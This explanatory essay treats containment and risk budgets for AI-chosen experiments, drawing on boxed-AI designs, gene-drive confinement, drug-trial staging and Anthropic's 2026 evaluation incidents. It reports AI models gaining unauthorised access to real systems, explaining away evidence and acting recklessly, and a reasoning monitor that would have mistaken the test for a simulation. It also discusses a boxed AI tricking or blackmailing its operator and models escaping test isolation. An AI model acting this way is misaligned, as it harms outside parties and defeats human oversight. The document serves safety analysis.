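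The operator would sit in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around the outside to block radio signals. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

A limit on planning would not be enough without the walls, because an episode may last long enough for outside events to affect its later rewards. For example, an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to threaten the operator before the last reward. BoMAI's walls block every path that leads out of the room and back to a reward within the same episode. The AI therefore has no incentive to control the outside world, however many steps the episode has.

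Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and its experience fits the theory that the reward is what the operator gave just as well as the theory that it is whatever number the computer's memory holds. An AI that believed the second theory might try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that would alter the memory.

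To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the AI favour theories that need little memory to compute what happens during an episode. Modelling the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than modelling only the room. They prove that, if this is true, the AI will probably eventually and permanently adopt theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The probability approaches 1 as the preference for small memory gets stronger.

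The theorem does not cover the period before the AI settles. The assumption about memory also rests on thin evidence, a comparison of ten programs in which those for larger simulated environments tended to use larger neural networks. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they accept that no real computer could run BoMAI as designed. The design is still useful as a precise account of what a sealed room can achieve.

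### After the door opens

Suppose the aquifer group asks BoMAI for the most informative test. It recommends the microbe, and the operator checks the 2.0 bits, gives full reward, then leaves and releases the microbe. BoMAI's planning covers only the time before the operator leaves, and the effects on the aquifer come later, so BoMAI neither gains nor loses reward if the microbe spreads.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct one. They don't consider a convincing but wrong answer dangerous, because people can learn from it. Once the operators discover the fault, they return to the room with a better understanding of the problem and can ask the AI for the best argument that its next proposal will fail.

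This kind of trial and error works if people notice the fault and can recover from it. With the microbe, they would notice after about five years and might not be able to recover. The group would do better to ask for objections before anyone leaves the room. Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant in which two AIs debate a question in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. A debate might reveal the five-year harm, provided one of the AIs could foresee it and the operator could follow the argument.

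The door also lets a person decide whether to act on the AI's answer, which has no effect outside the room until someone does. Cohen and colleagues rely on this when they consider whether BoMAI could blackmail its operator by threatening to cause damage outside. The operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. A laboratory that automatically carries out every recommendation loses this protection.

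### Several barriers at once

Containing an experiment is different from containing the AI that chose it. Biologists have thought hard about how to contain experiments on gene drives, which are genetic elements that offspring inherit more than the usual half of the time. A gene drive can spread through a wild population from a few escaped animals, so an escape could have effects as lasting as those of the bees' escape in Brazil.

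In *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (2015), Akbari, Bellen and colleagues disagreed about which precautions were necessary but agreed that any single one could fail. They recommended at least two stringent forms of confinement whenever possible. The forms they discuss include:

- **Physical:** researchers keep the animals behind barriers. In one fruit fly study, a single person handled the flies, in an insectary suitable for mosquitoes that carry human diseases.
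- **Molecular:** researchers split the drive into two parts, one of which spreads only in the presence of the other, while the other follows the ordinary rules of inheritance. They can also aim the drive at an artificial DNA sequence that no wild animal has.
- **Ecological:** researchers work in a place where the species has no wild population.

Akbari and colleagues argue that the benefits of combining these methods multiply because their weaknesses are independent. If one barrier fails once in 1,000 experiments, and a second does so for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in a million. The calculation changes if a single event can defeat both barriers. With a probability *c* of such an event, and probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ that each barrier fails on its own,

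$$P(\text{escape})=c+(1-c)\,q_1q_2$$

If *c* is 1 in 10,000, the probability of escape is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the multiplication gives. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of that probability, so a third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help.

Imperial College London uses several kinds of barrier to contain its malaria mosquitoes. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito* (2015) describes at least six doors between the insects and the outdoors, two levels of security cards, and a city too cold for the species. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (2025) reports that the work still relies on a secure insectary and the London climate. A mosquito on someone's sleeve could pass through all six doors, so they are not independent barriers. The climate is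 a separate barrier because a researcher's mistake cannot change it.

The climate no longer acts as a barrier once researchers move the work to places where the mosquito could survive. According to *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (2018), further testing eventually requires this move, and the confinement requirements will then differ.

For the aquifer microbe, the group could combine a sealed tank with a strain that needs a nutrient not found in groundwater. But Test C is informative because the microbe sustains itself underground, so using a strain that cannot do so would change what the experiment tests. Containment usually has this kind of drawback because it removes the conditions that made a field test worth running.

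### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that some of its supposedly isolated tests had been connected to the internet. It disclosed three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in a fuller assessment in September.

In each incident, a model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a practice target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. This happened in seven runs, and the same outside partner had built all the tests.

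Other layers of protection were missing or weak. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. This is standard in such tests, but much easier to justify if the test is isolated. The models' own judgement should have been another layer, but Anthropic found that they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly, although one stopped when it realised its mistake.

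Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably block this behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the test as a simulation. The model and its monitor would have failed for the same reason, so they could not have been counted as independent barriers.

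Anthropic also took until August to find one of the incidents, which had happened in January, because the first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. An organism that escaped in January could be widespread by August, so a group that relies on containment has to check that it works while the experiment is running.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented these incidents, but it considers isolation only one of several necessary layers of protection. In its July report, it also notes that OpenAI had just disclosed a more worrying kind of failure, in which several models broke out of an isolated test environment. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute was not a containment failure, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

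The Claude models were following instructions to attack a target, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how an AI that selects groundwater tests would behave. The incidents are much stronger evidence that competent people can be wrong about whether a system is contained.

### One volunteer at a time

The first person to take a new drug is necessarily exposed to its risks, so drug researchers limit how many people take it before its effects are known. They tightened their rules after a trial in London on 13 March 2006, in which six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases that had never been given to humans. It caused a cytokine storm, a violent release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals. *Living in LALA land* (2024) reports that all six men suffered severe effects and some were permanently injured.

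The developers had used results from animals to predict a harmless dose and had set the starting dose at a fraction of it, but this forecast of harm failed. According to *TGN1412*, an account of the drug's development, a subtle difference between the drug's target in monkeys and in humans may explain why the drug was so much more potent in people. The monkeys had also released low levels of cytokines, which, according to the same account, should have prompted more caution.

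A slower schedule would have reduced the damage even without a better forecast. The infusions began ten minutes apart. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that the official inquiry concluded the volunteers should have received the drug one at a time, with a period of observation in between. The reaction began so quickly that a one-day gap would have spared five of the six men.

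The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007. A revised version took effect in 2018, according to ECRIN's summary of the guideline (2017). Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* reports that the revision took account of a French trial in early 2016, in which a volunteer died after several daily doses. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* sets out roughly this procedure:

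1. One person receives the drug first, usually alongside one person who receives a placebo if the trial has one.
2. The rest of the group waits. The length of the wait depends on how the drug acts and how uncertain its effects are.
3. The researchers review all the data from the first person before anyone else in the group receives the drug.
4. The next group, which typically receives a higher dose, waits until the researchers have reviewed the results of the previous one.

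In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing stops immediately after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or two severe but less serious ones in the same group. Researchers may extend a review if new data warrant it, but they need formal approval to shorten one. This asymmetry is sensible because people under pressure to finish rarely ask for a longer wait.

The guideline also recommends monitoring people until their measurements return to normal or to their starting levels. If a drug blocks an enzyme, for example, monitoring should continue until the enzyme's activity is back to an acceptable percentage of its starting level. This monitoring period closely resembles the consequence horizon, with the acceptable percentage as the tolerance.

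### When harm takes longer than the wait

Waiting protects people only if the harm appears before the wait ends. In an example from EMA, researchers decide on the next dose after 48 hours, but a serious effect appears on day 7. Under the guideline, they should include such late effects in their next review. This protects later groups but not anyone who has already received the higher dose.

The value of a wait can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability that an experiment is harmful, and let *G*(*w*) be the share of harmful cases in which the harm would have appeared by time *w*. If nothing has gone wrong by then, the probability that harm is still to come is

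$$P(\text{harm later}\mid\text{none by } w)=\frac{p\,\big(1-G(w)\big)}{1-p\,G(w)}$$

For the microbe, *p* is 0.02. Suppose half of the harmful cases show by the end of year five and all by the end of year seven.

| Years of clean water | Harmful cases that would have shown | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.0% |
| 4 | None | 2.0% |
| 5 | Half | 1.0% |
| 7 | All | 0% |

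Four years of clean water are no evidence that the microbe is safe, although they would look like a good record. A group that releases the microbe at one site after another can confine the damage to the first site only if it waits longer between releases than the harm takes to appear.

Cancer researchers face a similar problem. Patients take many new drugs for months, and serious side effects often appear after the first treatment cycle, which usually lasts three or four weeks. But a trial that observed each patient for months before treating the next would take far too long. Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell's *Sequential Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials with Late-Onset Toxicities* (2000) offers a compromise, the time-to-event continual reassessment method. The method builds on an older one that estimates the risk of toxicity at each dose and updates the estimates as patients complete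 their observation periods.

The newer method also counts patients whose observation is incomplete. Let $p_d$ be the probability that dose *d* causes toxicity within the full observation period *T*. A patient who has gone a time *u* without toxicity contributes the factor

$$1-\frac{u}{T}\,p_d$$

to the likelihood, the quantity that measures how well a value of $p_d$ fits the data. A patient who has completed the period contributes $1-p_d$, and a patient who has had a toxic reaction contributes $p_d$. Three clean months out of six therefore count as half an observation. The trial can accept new patients without a pause, and it becomes more confident about a dose only gradually.

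Weighting by *u*/*T* assumes that toxicity is equally likely to appear at any time during the period. Researchers can use other weights if they know that it tends to appear late, but that knowledge has to come from outside the method. If the aquifer group chose a seven-year period and released the microbe at ten sites, one clean year would count as 10/7, or about 1.4, complete observations under the standard weights. The correct number is zero, because no harm could have appeared yet.

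Combining a long wait with containment works better. The group could keep the microbe in a sealed tank for seven years and release it only if the water stayed clean. With the values used earlier for the irreversibility effect (1 unit of good, 20 units of damage, and a 5% loss of value for each year of delay), this plan is worth

$$0.95^7\times0.98\approx0.68$$

An immediate release is worth 0.58, so even a seven-year delay is better than releasing immediately. The calculation assumes that the tank always reveals the harm. The tank would be worth less if it differed from the aquifer in some important way, as the monkeys differed from the volunteers.

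### How small risks add up

An AI connected to an automated laboratory might run thousands of experiments, and a risk that is negligible in one can become serious in all of them together. If an experiment causes lasting harm with probability *p*, it avoids harm with probability $1-p$. The probability that *n* independent experiments all avoid harm is $1-p$ multiplied by itself *n* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one lasting harm})=1-(1-p)^n$$

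| Risk of each experiment | 100 experiments | 1,000 experiments | 10,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the dye) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 in 100 (the microbe) | 87% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A guardrail that rejects any test with more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of lasting harm could still approve 1,000 tests just below that threshold, and lasting harm would then be more likely than not. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,000 only postpones the problem until the laboratory runs ten times as many tests. Limiting the risk of each test limits the total risk only if the number of tests is also limited.

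### A risk budget

A risk budget limits the total directly. The group starts with an amount *B*, the highest probability of lasting harm it will accept from all its experiments together. It approves an experiment only if the estimated risk $p_t$ fits within what is left, and then subtracts that risk:

$$B_{t+1}=B_t-p_t,\qquad p_t\le B_t$$

This has the same form as COPEx's budget constraint, with the probability of harm in place of cost. If the estimates are correct, the probability that at least one experiment causes lasting harm is at most *B*. This holds even if the experiments aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

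With a budget of 1%, the group could run the dye test 100 times but could never release the microbe, because one release would use 2%. A budget of 5% would allow two releases and 100 dye tests.

A system that plans only one step ahead will use the risk budget badly. Suppose another test yields 1.25 bits with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The system would choose it over the dye test, using ten times as much of the budget to gain 0.05 more bits. A longer planning horizon would give the system a reason to save the budget, but also a reason to persuade people to raise it. The earlier penalty of 100 bits times the probability of lasting harm avoids both problems, because it would lead a one-step system to choose the dye.

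Whether a group with a clean record should get its risk budget back is a harder question. One argument for restoring it is that past experiments can do no further harm once the time for their harms to appear has passed, so the group is back where it started. But the original promise covered the total risk, and a group that renewed a 1% budget every year for 50 years could reach a 39% chance of causing lasting harm at some point. That much risk may be acceptable for 50 years of research, but the group should accept it openly.

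The same problem arises when many groups have their own budgets. If 100 laboratories each use up a 1% budget on independent risks, the chance that at least one of them causes lasting harm is 63%. Someone therefore has to set a single budget for everyone who could damage the same thing, such as all the groups that test the same aquifer. Harms also differ in severity, so a budget that counts only probabilities should cover only harms of similar severity.

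### Errors that many experiments share

The formula for repeated experiments can fail when their outcomes are linked. Suppose a group uses the same dye in 1,000 very similar aquifers, and the 1 in 10,000 risk reflects uncertainty about the dye itself. The dye then harms all the aquifers or none. The chance of any harm is 0.01%, compared with 9.5% if the risks were independent, but any harm would spoil all 1,000 aquifers. The average number of spoiled aquifers is 0.1 in both cases. Most people would probably prefer the independent risks, since a town that loses one aquifer can get water from another.

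Errors in the forecasts are a more serious problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the forecaster underestimates every risk by a factor of 100, so that each test it rates at 1 in 10,000 really has a risk of 1 in 100. For 1,000 tests that are otherwise independent, the probability of at least one lasting harm is

$$0.9\times9.5\%+0.1\times99.996\%\approx18.6\%$$

This is about twice the 9.5% that the forecaster's own figures imply. The average number of harms rises even more, from 0.1 to about 1.1, because nearly all the harm occurs when the forecaster is wrong. A risk budget doesn't protect against these errors, because the group subtracts the same mistaken estimates from it.

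The Claude incidents show that an average can mislead when errors have a common cause. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million records and found unauthorised access of this severity in only the seven known runs, or about 1 in 69 million. But all seven came from tests built by one partner, so the rate among the misconfigured tests must have been far higher. The overall average would have badly understated the risk of the next test from that partner.

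A group can reduce this danger by limiting how many experiments depend on the same forecaster, supplier or piece of equipment before somebody checks it. If the group stopped after 100 tests, the probability of lasting harm would be about 7% instead of 18.6%. If the forecaster were wrong by a factor of 100, those tests would cause one harm on average, which could expose the error. If the harm appeared as slowly as the microbe's, however, the group would have to pause for years before a check could reveal the error.

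### What autonomous laboratories do

The autonomous laboratories of 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on a form of containment, though often not for safety. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems such as A-Lab, RoboChem and CRESt, in which robots carry out the experiments that software chooses. These systems work on narrow tasks, with goals and ranges of settings that people have fixed in advance. Most such platforms use robot arms bolted down or mounted on rails in a particular laboratory. A robot that can only mix the chemicals on its own bench cannot release a microbe into an aquifer, even if its software selects that experiment.

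Zhuang and colleagues mostly treat these restrictions as obstacles. They want systems that can run many cycles of research with little human help, move between instruments and revise their own hypotheses. Their definition includes explicit safety constraints. These would have to replace the protection that fixed equipment now provides as a side effect.

Some autonomous systems already work outdoors. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument on a Mars rover that takes longer measurements at interesting points, and a pair of ocean vehicles that choose where to sample based on the chlorophyll they detect. Both systems decide where to measure and deliberately change very little. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from intervention, in which a system deliberately changes what it studies, as the dye and microbe experiments would. They warn that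 physical experiments are often irreversible, but they class computational methods for safe exploration as an enabling technology, their term for work that has not yet produced a measured scientific result in a physical experiment.

Fixed equipment also doesn't limit how fast a laboratory runs experiments. Automation makes experiments easy to repeat, so a laboratory can accumulate risk quickly even if it stays within its permitted settings. It can also run hundreds of further tests before a slow harm from the first one appears. Laboratories whose experiments can do lasting harm would need waiting periods and a limit on total risk as well as a closed room.
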